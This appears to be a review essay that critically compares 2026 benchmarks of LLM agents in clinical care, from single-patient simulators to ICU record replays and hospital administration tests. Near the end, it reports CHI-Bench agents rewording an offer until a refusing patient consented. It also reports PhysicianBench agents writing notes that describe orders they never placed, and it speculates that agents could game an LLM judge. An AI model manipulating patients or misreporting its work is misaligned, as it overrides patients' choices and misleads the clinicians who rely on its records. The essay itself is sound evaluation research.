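Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, connected Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a commercial simulator for training clinicians. It shows a 3D patient and menus for talking, monitoring, testing, treating and making calls. The agent worked from screenshots, and it could also listen to the patient's lungs or watch a scan as video. Its harness listed every menu option at the start of a case and pressed whichever button the agent named, so the agent didn't have to navigate the menus with a mouse. Each case had a 20-minute time limit, and the clock kept running while the model generated its responses.

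A case ends in success once the user has taken all the required steps and stabilised the patient, and in failure if the user makes a dangerous mistake or runs out of time. The agent did each of four cases 60 times. BodyInteract supplied the outcomes of 14,691 runs by students, and one emergency physician did each case once.

| Case | Agent's completion rate | Students' completion rate | Physician |
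|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar, at home | 100% | 95% of 78 runs | Completed |
| Pneumonia | 88% | 78% of 2,175 runs | Completed |
| Stroke | 98% for stroke and heart failure combined | 94% of 11,553 runs | Completed |
| Heart failure | (see stroke) | 52% of 885 runs | Ran out of time |

Across the three emergency cases, the agent completed 95.0% of its runs and the students 89.3%. That comparison understates the agent's lead, because 79% of these student runs were of the stroke case, the easiest of the three. If each case counts equally, the students' rate falls to about 75%.

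The agent was also faster, taking 303 seconds per emergency case compared with the students' 484, but the interface explains some of the difference. People had to work through nested menus that the harness handled for the agent. In the heart failure case, the physician took more than one action a minute and still spent most of the 20 minutes navigating, so the timeout is poor evidence about the physician's medical skill. Meincke and colleagues had no information about the students' training, and some students may have changed the time limit.

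The agent was least reliable on the pneumonia case. It succeeded in 53 of 60 runs, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8) was about 0.35.

The agent also named pneumonia as the diagnosis in only 55% of those runs, compared with 94% for the students. It often chose sepsis instead, reasoning that the man's pneumonia had caused it. That is defensible for a patient with a high fever, a fast pulse and low oxygen, but the simulator accepts only one of its four options. In one run, the agent increased the oxygen when the first dose barely helped, ordered an X-ray and blood tests, gave antibiotics and fluids, and noted early sepsis. The man's heart rate was still dangerously high when the agent called a lung specialist. The call ended the case as a success, whereas in a hospital hours of sepsis care would have followed.

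The agent was less thorough than students in talking to patients, taking 22% of the recommended steps compared with their 62%. In the pneumonia case, it usually began several treatments before speaking to the man at all, which is risky when a patient might have a drug allergy. It also spent more on tests, averaging $660 per run on the two emergency cases that the physician completed, compared with $346 for the physician.

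During each run, Meincke and colleagues asked the agent several times how likely it thought each of the four diagnoses was. They conclude that its confidence was well calibrated, meaning that it was right about as often as its stated probabilities implied, and suggest that doctors could use this to decide when to rely on an agent. Their main evidence doesn't support the conclusion, because they grouped the answers by the probability the agent gave to the *correct* diagnosis. They found that the agent was right every time this was above 60%, but any model would be, since a diagnosis with more than half of the probability is always the top choice. A better test would group the answers by the agent's confidence in its top choice and count how often that choice was correct.

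### A six-hour shift with four beds

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, proposed a test in which the agent manages a department instead of one patient. One half of their Clinical Environment Simulator tracks beds, staff and equipment, and the other half simulates how each patient's illness develops and responds to treatment. An agent that orders too many tests for one patient can use up capacity that another patient needs. The proposal also includes shifts with simultaneous emergencies and system failures.

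*Asclepius* reports results from a working version of the simulator, in its standard configuration only. Four of the paper's five researchers had also helped to propose the simulator. The agent is the only emergency physician on a six-hour shift, which consists of 72 turns of five simulated minutes. Twelve patients arrive at different times. The department has six nurses, four beds and one scanner of each kind. A full history and examination takes 10 minutes of the agent's time, so examining everyone once takes two hours. A basic blood chemistry test takes 30 minutes, an MRI scan takes 40, and cultures take about 24 hours, so their results arrive after the shift ends. The four beds provide 24 hours of bed time in total, an average of two hours per patient.

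Some patients have minor problems and never get worse. Each of the others has a hidden deadline. Moderately ill patients, such as those with sepsis but not shock, have 90 to 120 minutes, and severely ill patients, such as those in shock from bleeding, have 30 to 60. If the agent misses the deadline for completing the critical actions, the patient's vital signs start to worsen and recover only after the agent completes them. A severely ill patient may eventually need resuscitation, which takes another 20 to 30 minutes of the agent's time.

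The simulator thus assumes the harm from delay that researchers have struggled to measure in real sepsis patients. This makes it useful for testing whether an agent acts on time, but a recovery in the simulator is weak evidence that the same treatment would have saved a real patient.

After the shift, an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, grades the care of each patient from 1 to 5 on four things:

- **Diagnosis:** An exact match earns 5, and a different but defensible diagnosis earns 4.
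- **Critical actions:** The grade depends on the share of required treatments and other steps that the agent completed.
- **Timeliness:** The grade depends on whether the agent finished before the hidden deadline, and it can't exceed 3 if any required action is missing.
- **Disposition:** The grade depends on whether the agent sent the patient to the right place, such as home, a ward or an operating theatre.

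Because of the limit on timeliness, an agent that omits a treatment can lose marks twice.

### Right diagnosis, missing treatment

*Asclepius* tested four agents on ten batches of twelve patients. Three of them, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, received only a short task description and access to the simulator. The fourth, the baseline, was also Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, but it had 17 clinical tools and a handwritten operating manual.

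| Agent | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Baseline | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |

All four scored much higher on diagnosis than on critical actions. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the judge grades the two by different rules, and nobody has established that a 3 for diagnosis is as good as a 3 for critical actions. The share of correctly diagnosed patients who got no treatment for their disease is a more direct measure, and for the baseline agent it was 19%.

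In a case of probable sepsis, the baseline agent admitted the patient without giving an antibiotic. The patient had advanced bladder cancer, abdominal pain, a fever, pus in the urine and failing kidneys, which together suggested a urinary infection that had spread. The agent dealt with the cancer and the abnormal blood chemistry but not the infection. In another case, it correctly identified a dangerously fast heart rhythm and gave a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's pulse rose from 135 to 153 and the oxygen level fell from 95% to 86%.

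*Asclepius* uses the 19% figure to measure incomplete treatment. It measures fading adherence to instructions by the share of patients whom the agent sent home, admitted or transferred after ordering at most one treatment, which breaks the manual's rule to treat first. This share rose from 16% in the first two hours of the shift to 57% in the last two. It measures later care of sicker patients by the difference in average timeliness between non-severe and severe patients, which was 1.13 points.

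The rise from 16% to 57% could have happened because the agent was hurrying to clear the department before the shift ended, or coping with a longer queue, rather than neglecting its manual. The researchers argue that the comparison between agents is fair because all of them face the same patients in the same order, so the late hours are equally hard for everyone. But an agent that works slowly in the second hour has more people waiting in the fifth. A tester could investigate by handing the department to a fresh copy of the agent after four hours, with the same queue and complete notes. If the fresh copy also sent many patients on almost untreated, crowding would be a better explanation than declining adherence to the manual.

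The timeliness gap has a more serious flaw. "Severe" means the 20 patients whose encounters the judge rated 2 or less overall in the baseline runs, and isn't based on the simulator's own severity classes. If the judge gave some of those low ratings because care was late, the definition itself creates part of the gap. The gap would also tend to shrink in any other set of runs, even with the same agent, because some of the 20 encounters would have gone badly by chance. Using the simulator's severity classes would avoid both problems.

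### A rewritten manual, a skills library and three subagents

The researchers then tried to improve the baseline agent by changing its harness. They had a second agent rewrite the operating manual over ten rounds. After each round of shifts, the second agent read the grades, the actions and the missed treatments, and edited the manual to prevent failures that had affected at least three patients. The researchers kept the seventh version, which had the best overall score. In this version, the baseline agent had to check seven categories of treatment before sending a patient on. The manual also had 13 new entries on handling particular conditions, including a clot in the lungs.

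They also added a skills library, a set of reference pages on drugs, doses and common mistakes that the agent can consult during the shift. Finally, they moved three recurring decisions to subagents, which are separate calls to the model with their own context windows. One chooses the next patient, one forms the diagnosis and one looks for missing treatments. The subagents' instructions contain only material from the original manual, so any benefit comes from dividing the work.

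These are the results across all ten batches:

| Configuration | Critical actions | Timeliness | Sent on almost untreated, early → late | Correctly diagnosed but untreated | Timeliness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.94 | 3.34 | 16% → 57% | 19% | 1.13 |
| With skills library | 3.16 | 3.56 | 10% → 28% | 14% | 1.10 |
| With subagents | 3.11 | 3.42 | 13% → 29% | 20% | 0.98 |
| With rewritten manual | 3.32 | 3.68 | 7% → 39% | 7% | 0.94 |
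| With all three | 3.67 | 3.79 | 10% → 12% | 9% | 0.23 |

Of the three changes, only the rewritten manual produced statistically significant gains by itself, on critical actions and timeliness. The manual was meant to keep the agent from drifting from its instructions, but the skills library and the subagents each reduced the late rise more. The library was meant to prevent incomplete treatment, but the manual did more to prevent it. With all three changes, the late rise nearly disappeared. *Asclepius* concludes that the failures are linked and that fixing them takes all three changes.

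The results on new patients make this doubtful. The second agent had rewritten the manual to do well on six of the batches, and the researchers withheld the other four, which had 48 patients in total. Across all ten batches, the full system gained 0.73 points on critical actions and 0.45 on timeliness, both significant. On the four held-out batches, it gained 0.63 on critical actions (*p* = 0.024), but its gains of 0.31 on timeliness and 0.19 overall were not significant.

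*Asclepius* describes the 0.63-point gain as a 22% improvement, but that calculation treats a scale from 1 to 5 as if it started at zero. The full system covered about 30% of the distance between the baseline's grade and a perfect one.

The rewritten manual alone raised the overall score by 0.27 on the six batches used to develop it, but by only 0.04 on the four held-out batches. Picking the best of ten versions favours one that happened to have good runs, which may account for some of that drop. The subagents alone scored slightly below the baseline on the six development batches, but reached 3.97 on the held-out ones, the same as the full system. When the researchers kept the library and subagents and changed only the manual, the new version added 0.02 points on the held-out batches, which is indistinguishable from zero. The full system probably helps the agent complete more treatments,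 but one can't tell from the data which parts are needed.

### Why one patient looks easy and twelve look hard

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 95% of the emergency cases in BodyInteract. The Gemini agent in *Asclepius* scored 1.43 out of 5 for critical actions, although the paper cites the newer Gemini 3 for that agent. A weaker model therefore doesn't explain the poor results on the shifts.

The harness probably explains more. In BodyInteract, the agent started with a list of everything it could do, which included giving antibiotics and so served as a reminder. In the shift simulator, the agent has to think of the right items to order from a catalogue of 6,888. Better tools and a manual raised Claude Code's timeliness score from 2.65 to 3.34.

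BodyInteract and the shift also end cases differently. A BodyInteract case continues until the user completes every required step, makes a critical error or runs out of time, so an agent that has forgotten the antibiotic still has the patient and can notice that the case isn't over. On the shift, the agent can admit a patient after giving only half the treatment and move on, as it did with the patient who had bladder cancer. BodyInteract gives an agent little chance to make that mistake, so its completion rates can't show how often an agent would.

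The amount of work per patient may be similar. The baseline agent called its model 359 times per shift, about 30 times per patient, and the BodyInteract agent took an average of 31 steps in the pneumonia case, though a model call and a simulator step aren't quite equivalent. But on the shift, the agent has to switch between patients, and a test result for one may arrive while it is dealing with another. The baseline agent handled all twelve patients in a single context window.

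The physician needed about nine minutes for each emergency case that ended in success, whereas a shift would occupy a physician for up to six hours. The shift is a borderline case under METR's rule against tasks that anyone could split, because twelve physicians could take one patient each, and the patients would affect one another only through the shared beds, nurses and scanners. The shift therefore tests switching between patients and setting priorities more than completing a long chain of dependent steps. The six hours of care for the man with the clot depended more on remembering what had already happened to him.

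Neither study varied the number of patients while keeping everything else the same. A tester could run the same agent in the shift simulator with one, four and twelve patients. If it still omitted treatments with one patient and plenty of beds, something other than workload would be the cause, such as gaps in its knowledge or a tendency to stop once it has a diagnosis.

### The judge, the single runs and the missing physicians

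GPT-4.1 generates the patients' vital signs and test results and also grades the agent, so a gap in its medical knowledge could affect both the simulation and the grades. To check the grades, the researchers had four other models regrade the baseline and the full system on all 120 patients. Across the five judges, the full system's gain over the baseline ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 on critical actions and from 0.45 to 0.72 on timeliness, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge's preferences. But all five judges used the same answer keys, so any mistake in the keys would affect all their grades.

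An appendix to *Asclepius* also reports an earlier comparison of the judge with a human rater on 48 encounters. Their agreement was 0.93 for diagnosis and 0.86 for both critical actions and timeliness, where 1 is perfect. None of those encounters came from the agents in this study, and no clinician has checked these agents' grades.

The agent may also have learned to get better grades from the judge without giving better care. The grade for critical actions rewards required treatments, and the published grading rules list no deduction for unnecessary ones. A manual rewritten to raise that grade could lead an agent to order treatments that patients don't need, much as the sepsis bundle can encourage overtreatment. The researchers could check for this by counting the unnecessary treatments each configuration gave.

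Hindsight may also make the diagnosis scores too high, because the simulator's patients come from records of real emergency visits, which often reflect what doctors learned later. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this effect on 1,053 hospital admissions. Four fairly small models picked the right disease category from 50 options in 25.4% of cases when they read a description based on the triage record and the patient's earlier history, and in 39.7% when they read a summary written in the style of an existing benchmark. Deleting the names of diseases left the gap unchanged. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because their triage version lacks the history that a doctor takes on arrival. They didn't test the shift simulator, but if its patient descriptions have the same problem, diagnosis on the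 shifts is easier than in a real emergency department, and the gap between diagnosis and treatment looks wider than it should.

Each configuration worked each shift only once. The significance tests account for differences between patients and between batches, but not for how much the same agent varies from run to run. One bad hour could lower the grades of several patients at once. A simpler check is to count batches. The full system beat the baseline on critical actions in all ten. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all ten by chance only once in 512 times. On the four held-out batches alone, one of them would win all four by chance one time in eight. Meincke and colleagues' study has the opposite weakness, with 60 runs of each case but only four cases.

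The largest omission is a human baseline. Physicians have used the simulator, and some of the 48 encounters in the comparison with the human rater came from their sessions. But *Asclepius*, including its appendices, reports no physician scores on its ten batches. Without them, it is hard to judge how bad a score of 2.94 for critical actions is. A physician with twelve patients and four beds might also leave treatments out, as hospitals often do with the sepsis bundle. Five emergency physicians could each work the four held-out shifts, after enough practice not to lose time to the menus. Their 20 runs would provide a standard for the agents, and any required action missing from most of those runs would be worth checking for a mistake in the answer key.

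## Tests built from hospital records

Hospital records describe real illnesses, with odd test results and changes of plan, but an agent's actions can't change what happened. A simulated patient can respond to anything the agent does, though only in ways the simulator allows. Most of the tests described here use MIMIC-IV, a large collection of anonymised records from one American academic hospital. Some researchers replay stored admissions and question the agent along the way, while others have it work inside a copy of a record system.

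### Replaying an admission

To replay an admission, researchers sort everything in the record by time, including vital signs, test results, drugs and notes. They pick a moment, give the agent only what came before it, and ask a question or require a decision. Then they release the next stretch of the record and ask again. In the invented case of the 68-year-old man with suspected pneumonia, an agent questioned at 3:10 p.m. would see the X-ray, the antibiotic and two low blood pressure readings, but not the 7:00 scan that reveals a clot.

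Hiding future results from the agent takes care, because most MIMIC-IV entries have two times: when staff took a sample or did a scan, and when the result became available to read. The man's nurse took blood cultures at 2:15. If the replay released the result by that time, the agent would see at 2:15 which bacterium grew, a day or more before anyone knew.

*EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis in emergency patients, measures how much this matters. Its main results go by the earlier time. When its researchers switched to the later time for laboratory results and radiology reports, 19.3% of the reports and 2.7% of the laboratory results disappeared, and the model's F1 score fell from 0.546 to 0.512. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right answers that it gives:

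$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The average loss is modest, but it could be much larger in a test where the decision depends on one slow result.

Doctors' actions can also reveal the answer. If the record for 2:30 shows a nurse giving an antibiotic, an agent asked what to do at 2:30 can copy it. Researchers can remove the actions from the current period, but they have to leave the earlier ones in, or the patient's later condition would make no sense. So even if the agent would have withheld the antibiotic at 2:30, the record at 3:10 shows that the patient received it. The doctors' actions replace the agent's before every new question, so its mistakes never accumulate. A replay can test whether an agent keeps track of a long illness, but not whether it can recover from its own errors.

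### RealICU's half-hour windows

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replays 94 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, each from a different patient. It divides every stay into 30-minute windows because doctors and nurses took 80.3% of their actions within half an hour of the previous one.

At each window Shen and colleagues tested, the agent had to say whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating. It also had to list up to five acute problems and up to five actions for the next hour. For a fourth task, they checked its recommendations against red flags, which are actions that could harm that patient at that moment. The agent didn't have to name the red flags itself.

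Five senior intensive-care physicians wrote the answers after reading the patient's whole stay, including what happened after the window. At least two of them labeled each window independently, and only labels they agreed on counted, which produced 930 labeled windows. To cover the stays more densely, Shen and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the full records and had it label 11,862 windows. Its labels matched the physicians' with an F1 of at least 0.895 on every task.

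Dropping disagreements helps meet Anthropic's standard that two experts should reach the same verdict on a test task. It also removes some of the situations where doctors find it hardest to know what to do. Agreement was lowest on recommended actions, at 0.826, compared with 0.985 on the patient's status.

### Four ways to give an agent the past

Shen and colleagues compared four designs, using the same instructions for the final answer. One gave the model the whole record so far and another gave it only the current window. A third searched the record for the five windows most similar to the current one. The fourth was their own system, ICU-Evo, which keeps five kinds of memory:

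- recent measurements in full
- trends in vital signs and laboratory values
- a permanent log of critical events
- a running summary of the stay
- hypotheses about what is driving this patient's illness

Ordinary software updates the measurements and trends at every window. A language model adds to the log and the summary every six hours. It also proposes hypotheses and keeps those with more evidence for them than against them.

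These are GPT-5.4's results on the 930 windows:

| What the model received | Status correct | At least one acute problem right | Share of acute problems found | At least one action right | Share of actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record so far | 29% | 51% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Current window only | 23% | 50% | 29% | 38% | 28% |
| Similar windows | 29% | 60% | 35% | 48% | 40% |
| ICU-Evo | 31% | 87% | 57% | 68% | 53% |

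ICU-Evo helped a great deal with problems and actions, but it still missed nearly half of the recommended actions. The share it missed matters more for sustained performance than whether it got at least one right, because a patient in septic shock needs both fluid and an antibiotic, and perhaps a vasopressor.

Most of ICU-Evo's benefit may come from its running summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro got at least one acute problem right in 46% of windows when it saw only the current window, 73% when it also had the summary, and 82% with all of ICU-Evo.

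On patient status, the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with ICU-Evo, agreed with the physicians on 46% of the windows. A program that always answered "stable" would have agreed with them on about 63%, because that is the share they called stable. The agent did beat the constant answer on macro-F1, which gives the three categories equal weight (0.365 against about 0.26), so it had some ability to recognise change. But it also often reported change that the physicians didn't see, which would mean frequent false alarms on a ward.

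### How often was the advice harmful?

Of the recommendations from GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo, 47.3% matched a red flag, about twice the 23.4% for the design that retrieved similar windows. Shen and colleagues call this a trade-off between recall and safety, in which an agent that suggests more of the right treatments also suggests dangerous ones more often.

The paper's other figures contradict the 47.3%. In the five largest disease groups, which include 82% of the patients, the rate for the same agent was between 10% and 18%. The remaining patients would need a rate of nearly 200% to bring the average up to 47.3%. The paper also reports 394 harmful recommendations, which would be about 8% of the 4,650 made across 930 windows, at five per window. Perhaps 47.3% is the share of windows with at least one harmful recommendation, since 394 is 42% of 930.

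The trade-off itself is also less clear than the headline suggests. On the larger set of windows, GPT-5.4's harmful rate was 9.0% with ICU-Evo and 9.6% with retrieval. It did rise for the other two models, from 7.3% to 8.7% for Gemini and from 22.5% to 29.2% for Qwen3-235B. (Gemini's published scores for recommended actions with ICU-Evo are identical to GPT-5.4's and higher than Gemini's own score in any of the five disease groups, which looks like a copying error.)

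Even a rate of 8% is far too high for intensive care. Of the 394 harmful recommendations, 135 concerned blood pressure and vasopressors, 64 fluid balance, 54 blood thinners, and 53 ventilation or sedation. Shen and colleagues found that agents tend to recognise part of a syndrome and then propose its whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons against it. An agent that ordered the full 2,400 millilitres of fluid for the man with heart failure would be making this mistake.

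Errors in the automatic matching could affect these counts. A small language model checked whether a recommendation and a label meant the same thing. On 100 test pairs, it made no false matches and found 92% of the true ones. But the test would need many pairs like "start the vasopressor" and "stop the vasopressor" to show that the model can distinguish opposite recommendations with similar wording.

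### Anchoring, and the patients with sepsis

Shen and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which an agent commits to an early view of the patient and doesn't revise it. Their main evidence is that when they removed the hypotheses from Qwen3-235B's memory, it recommended at least one correct action in 60% of windows, up from 53%.

But removing the log of critical events helped almost as much, and removing the trends or the summary also helped. Qwen may simply recommend better treatments when it has less to read. Removing the hypotheses also raised its rate of harmful advice slightly, from 11.7% to 14.1%. A more direct test of anchoring would count how many hours the agent took to change its assessment of the patient in windows where the physicians changed theirs.

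Sepsis and severe infection accounted for 15 of the patients (16%). When given these patients' whole records, all three models got at least one recommended action right in only 14 to 16% of windows. GPT-5.4 reached 70% with ICU-Evo and 43% with retrieval. Gemini, however, did slightly better with retrieval than with ICU-Evo. Shen and colleagues suggest that sepsis treatment is repetitive enough for similar earlier windows to be a good guide, but that explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4's results. With 15 patients and one run per set-up, the difference for Gemini could be due to chance.

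### Copying doctors and being right

A simpler way to grade a replay is to compare the agent's choices with what the doctors did. The physicians in RealICU rated 2,196 recorded actions and considered 72% of them best practice, 22% acceptable and 5% potentially harmful. One window in ten contained at least one potentially harmful action. An agent would get full marks for copying the record, including the potentially harmful actions, and would lose marks for avoiding those actions or for choosing a different but equally good drug.

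Hindsight labels avoid rewarding an agent for copying mistakes, but they can penalise a reasonable decision. Giving fluid for the man's low blood pressure was sensible at 3:10, when everyone thought he had pneumonia, but a reviewer who had read the 7:00 scan might mark it as a red flag. The fairest standard is what a good doctor would do with the information available at the time.

Reviewers could apply that standard by labeling each window before reading what came next. If they labeled it again after finishing the record, the changes would measure the effect of hindsight. Neither set of labels would show whether the patient would have done better on the agent's treatment, because the patient never received it.

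Hindsight also complicates one of Shen and colleagues' main conclusions. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged patient status with an F1 of 0.987 when it had the whole stay, but only 0.365 when it used ICU-Evo and had only past data. They infer that agents have enough medical knowledge but fail to combine evidence over time. That may be true, but the gap reflects both weak reasoning and the absence of later information that the agent could not have had. Anyone would find it easier to say that a patient was deteriorating at noon after reading that he collapsed at two.

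### Asking before deciding

In *ClinEnv*, the model starts each stage of an admission with no information and has to request what it needs, whereas RealICU's agents receive their information automatically. To build the test, a language model read the discharge notes of 3,509 MIMIC-IV admissions, listed the doctors' main decisions and found when each was made. The record stops just before each decision, and the model under test must choose drugs, procedures or diagnoses. An admission has 2.65 stages on average.

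Before deciding, the model can question four sources: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the patient's earlier discharge notes. GPT-5.4-mini plays each role and sees only the part of the record that belongs to it. The model can't change its decisions later, but they don't affect the patient, because the next stage follows from what the doctors actually did.

The fixed record also limits the information available to the model. If the model orders a blood test to check for a clot, but the doctors never ordered that test, it gets no result, and the order can count as wasted money. A doctor who was right to order a test that the original team didn't order would score badly for the same reason.

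The scoring gives partial credit for similar drugs, using an international classification in which the codes of related drugs begin with the same characters. If the doctors started ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic for pneumonia, cefepime would score 0.6 and levofloxacin 0.3. Levofloxacin can be a good choice for pneumonia, but it scores low because it belongs to a different chemical family. Proposing to stop ceftriaxone when the doctors started it scores zero.

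The best of the seven models, GPT-5.4, had an overall F1 of 0.306. The others were two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and four models from the much older Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. GPT-5.4 scored 0.511 on diagnoses and 0.172 on stages that required treatment decisions. Agents in the *Asclepius* emergency shifts also did better at diagnosis than at treatment. In GPT-5.4's results, though, some of the difference must come from the scoring, because a patient usually has one correct diagnosis but several acceptable treatments.

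Scores on treatment decisions fell sharply as an admission progressed. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 0.21 at the first treatment-decision stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. Over the same period, it went from asking about 4 questions per stage to more than 50, but the share of important facts it obtained stayed at about 45%. It was asking for information it already had or that nobody could provide.

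That looks like the model losing track of the case, but only long admissions have a fourth stage, and those patients probably have more complicated illnesses. Comparing the first and fourth stages of the same admissions would remove part of the difference between patients. Giving a model everything known by the fourth stage, without making it work through the first three, would then test whether the long record of its own earlier work was the problem.

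The researchers conclude that clinical reasoning limits models more than access to information does, because obtaining more facts barely correlated with making better decisions. But some facts are more useful than others, and GPT-5.4 obtained 89% of the nurse's information but only 25% of the laboratory's. A model could collect every blood pressure reading and still miss the culture result that should determine the antibiotic.

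The set-up also makes one part of the job much easier by giving the model the number of drugs, procedures and diagnoses to submit at each stage. The model never has to notice that a treatment is due, which was the hard part of remembering the man's second lactate test.

### Remembering earlier admissions

Some patients return to hospital repeatedly, and facts from one stay may be out of date by the next. *LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find facts, reason about time and make decisions using these patients' histories. It is built from the records of 335 MIMIC-IV patients, who average 19.7 admissions each, with about 45 events per admission, or nearly 900 events per patient.

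Models used dates written in the record well but had trouble working out timing that the record only implied. For example, a note that a rash began "two days after the new tablets" has no date, so a reader has to find out when the tablets started. Search and memory systems improved the retrieval of facts, but performance on decisions depended mostly on what was in the model's immediate context.

An agent using hospital records needs to recognize when a fact is out of date. *MedCache* (2026) tests memory on 91 patients with 1,152 admissions, spread over an average of 5.8 years. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that using outdated evidence was the most common error for seven of the eight systems in its error analysis. When asked for a patient's latest laboratory value, three systems gave an earlier one from the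 same admission. In the sepsis example, this would mean reporting a lactate of 3.1 after the second test came back at 4.6.

Haghifam and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model check old facts whenever new ones arrive. If a doctor increases a patient's insulin, the system moves the old dose from the current facts to a history store, where it can still be used to answer questions about past treatment. On one test, this method caught 54% of outdated facts and left the rest listed as current. Fixed rules caught 29%.

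GPT-5 answered more accurately on three of four tests without such a memory system, when it received as much of the raw record as would fit. On the test with the longest records, it scored 63.2% with the raw record and 52.9% with the memory, even though two thirds of the raw records were too long to fit and lost their oldest entries. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored clearly higher with the memory on two tests and slightly lower on the other two.

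In RealICU, by contrast, the whole record was a poor basis for treatment decisions. One of many differences between the tests is that a question such as "what is the current dose?" has an answer somewhere in the text, while judging whether a patient is getting worse means working through hundreds of measurements.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026), which uses Chinese-language pregnancy records from a single hospital, shows similar problems outside MIMIC-IV. Models did well when given the relevant evidence, but worse when they had to use a whole visit or the patient's full history. Agents that searched the record did best. Errors also tended to occur together in the same patients, so multiplying one average accuracy across decisions, as *p^n* does, would underestimate how many patients have no errors.

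### Placing orders in a record system

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a doctor's work in a medical record system. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for written advice. Each task runs in a copy of a record system containing one patient's altered and anonymised Stanford record. The agent searches the chart, places orders and prescriptions, and writes a note.

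In a task about an irregular heartbeat, for instance, the agent may have to calculate the patient's stroke risk from diagnoses in the chart, decide whether a blood thinner is justified, and document the plan. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in that task. A program checks that orders exist in the system, while an LLM judge grades reasoning and notes. Physicians reviewed every task.

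GPT-5.5 was the best of 12 models, completing 46.3% of the tasks on average. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, that corresponds to a pass rate of about 89% per checkpoint if failures are independent. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7% and sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by stating that a patient wasn't taking a stomach medicine that the record listed. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls, 42 per task compared with 25, and quoted the data more often.

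Both models usually got the general approach right but left something out, such as a dose or a follow-up test. In a typical failure to act, the agent described the correct order in its note but never placed it, so a doctor reading the note would think the test had been ordered.

Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck because it accounts for about half of all failed checkpoints. That doesn't follow without knowing how many checkpoints test reasoning. If about half of them do, reasoning checkpoints fail about as often as the others.

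### Insurance approvals and care plans

Hospitals also do much administrative work that follows long written rules. *CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this work with 75 tasks in simulated hospital and insurance software. Its patients are invented, not taken from records. In a third of the tasks, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In another third, it reviews such requests for the insurer. In the rest, it contacts a patient and writes a care plan. The agent has a handbook of 1,290 documents, and it can't take back a case after submitting it to the next person.

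The best of 30 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of the tasks. People needed 21 steps per task on average and the agent took 76. With a different LLM judge, the score fell to 21.8%.

Both *PhysicianBench* and *CHI-Bench* ran every task three times, which makes it possible to calculate pass^3:

| Test and agent | Average success | All three runs succeed | Expected if every task were equally hard |
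|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
| PhysicianBench, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| CHI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% | 2.2% |
| CHI-Bench, GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 0.9% |

The agents were far more consistent than one would expect from the last column, so they could probably do some of the tasks dependably, but three runs are too few to identify which ones.

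In another experiment, agents received all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session and could do them in any order. Average success fell to 3.8%. GPT-5.5 fell from 32.0% to 2.7% on insurance reviews, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 32.0% to 2.7% on care plans. Neither agent submitted any requests for approval, so the 8% of those tasks that still passed presumably didn't need it.

The context window doesn't explain the collapse. Claude Opus 4.7 never filled its million tokens, while GPT-5.5's harness had to shorten its history several times, and the two finished similar numbers of cases. In the inspected sessions, agents started almost every case but finished few, with a median of 21 open at once. The cases are independent, so a harness could avoid the problem by starting a new session for each one.

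When a second agent played the insurer, success on 23 approval requests fell from 30.4% to zero. Success required both sides to do everything right, and most cases stalled before the insurer's doctor made a decision.

Some agents also finished work in ways a hospital shouldn't accept. In 337 of 5,886 failed runs, the patient refused a care programme and the agent kept rewording the offer until the patient said yes. A test that checked only whether the patient consented would have passed these runs.

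### How the tests compare

| Test | Elapsed time covered | Steps | What the agent's actions change | Who set the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealICU | Hours to about 75 days | One set of answers per window | Nothing | Physicians, or a model, who had read the whole stay |
| ClinEnv | One admission | 2.65 stages on average, each with several questions | Nothing | The doctors who treated the patient |
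| LongMedBench | About 20 admissions | About 900 recorded events per patient | Nothing in the stored history | Derived from the patient's records |
| PhysicianBench | One session with a chart | 16 to 42 tool calls on average, depending on the model | The record, but not the patient | Physicians who wrote and reviewed the tasks |
| CHI-Bench | One administrative case | 21 for people, 76 for the best agent | The case, and what simulated people do next | Written policies, a worked solution and reviewers |

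The tests that require the most actions involve little or no waiting, and those that span the most time require the fewest actions. RealICU comes closest to testing hours of sepsis care, but its harness calls the agent at every tested window, so the agent never has to remember to check on the patient. Its answer key also leaves out routine monitoring, so an agent that forgot the man's second lactate test at 4:00 would lose no marks.

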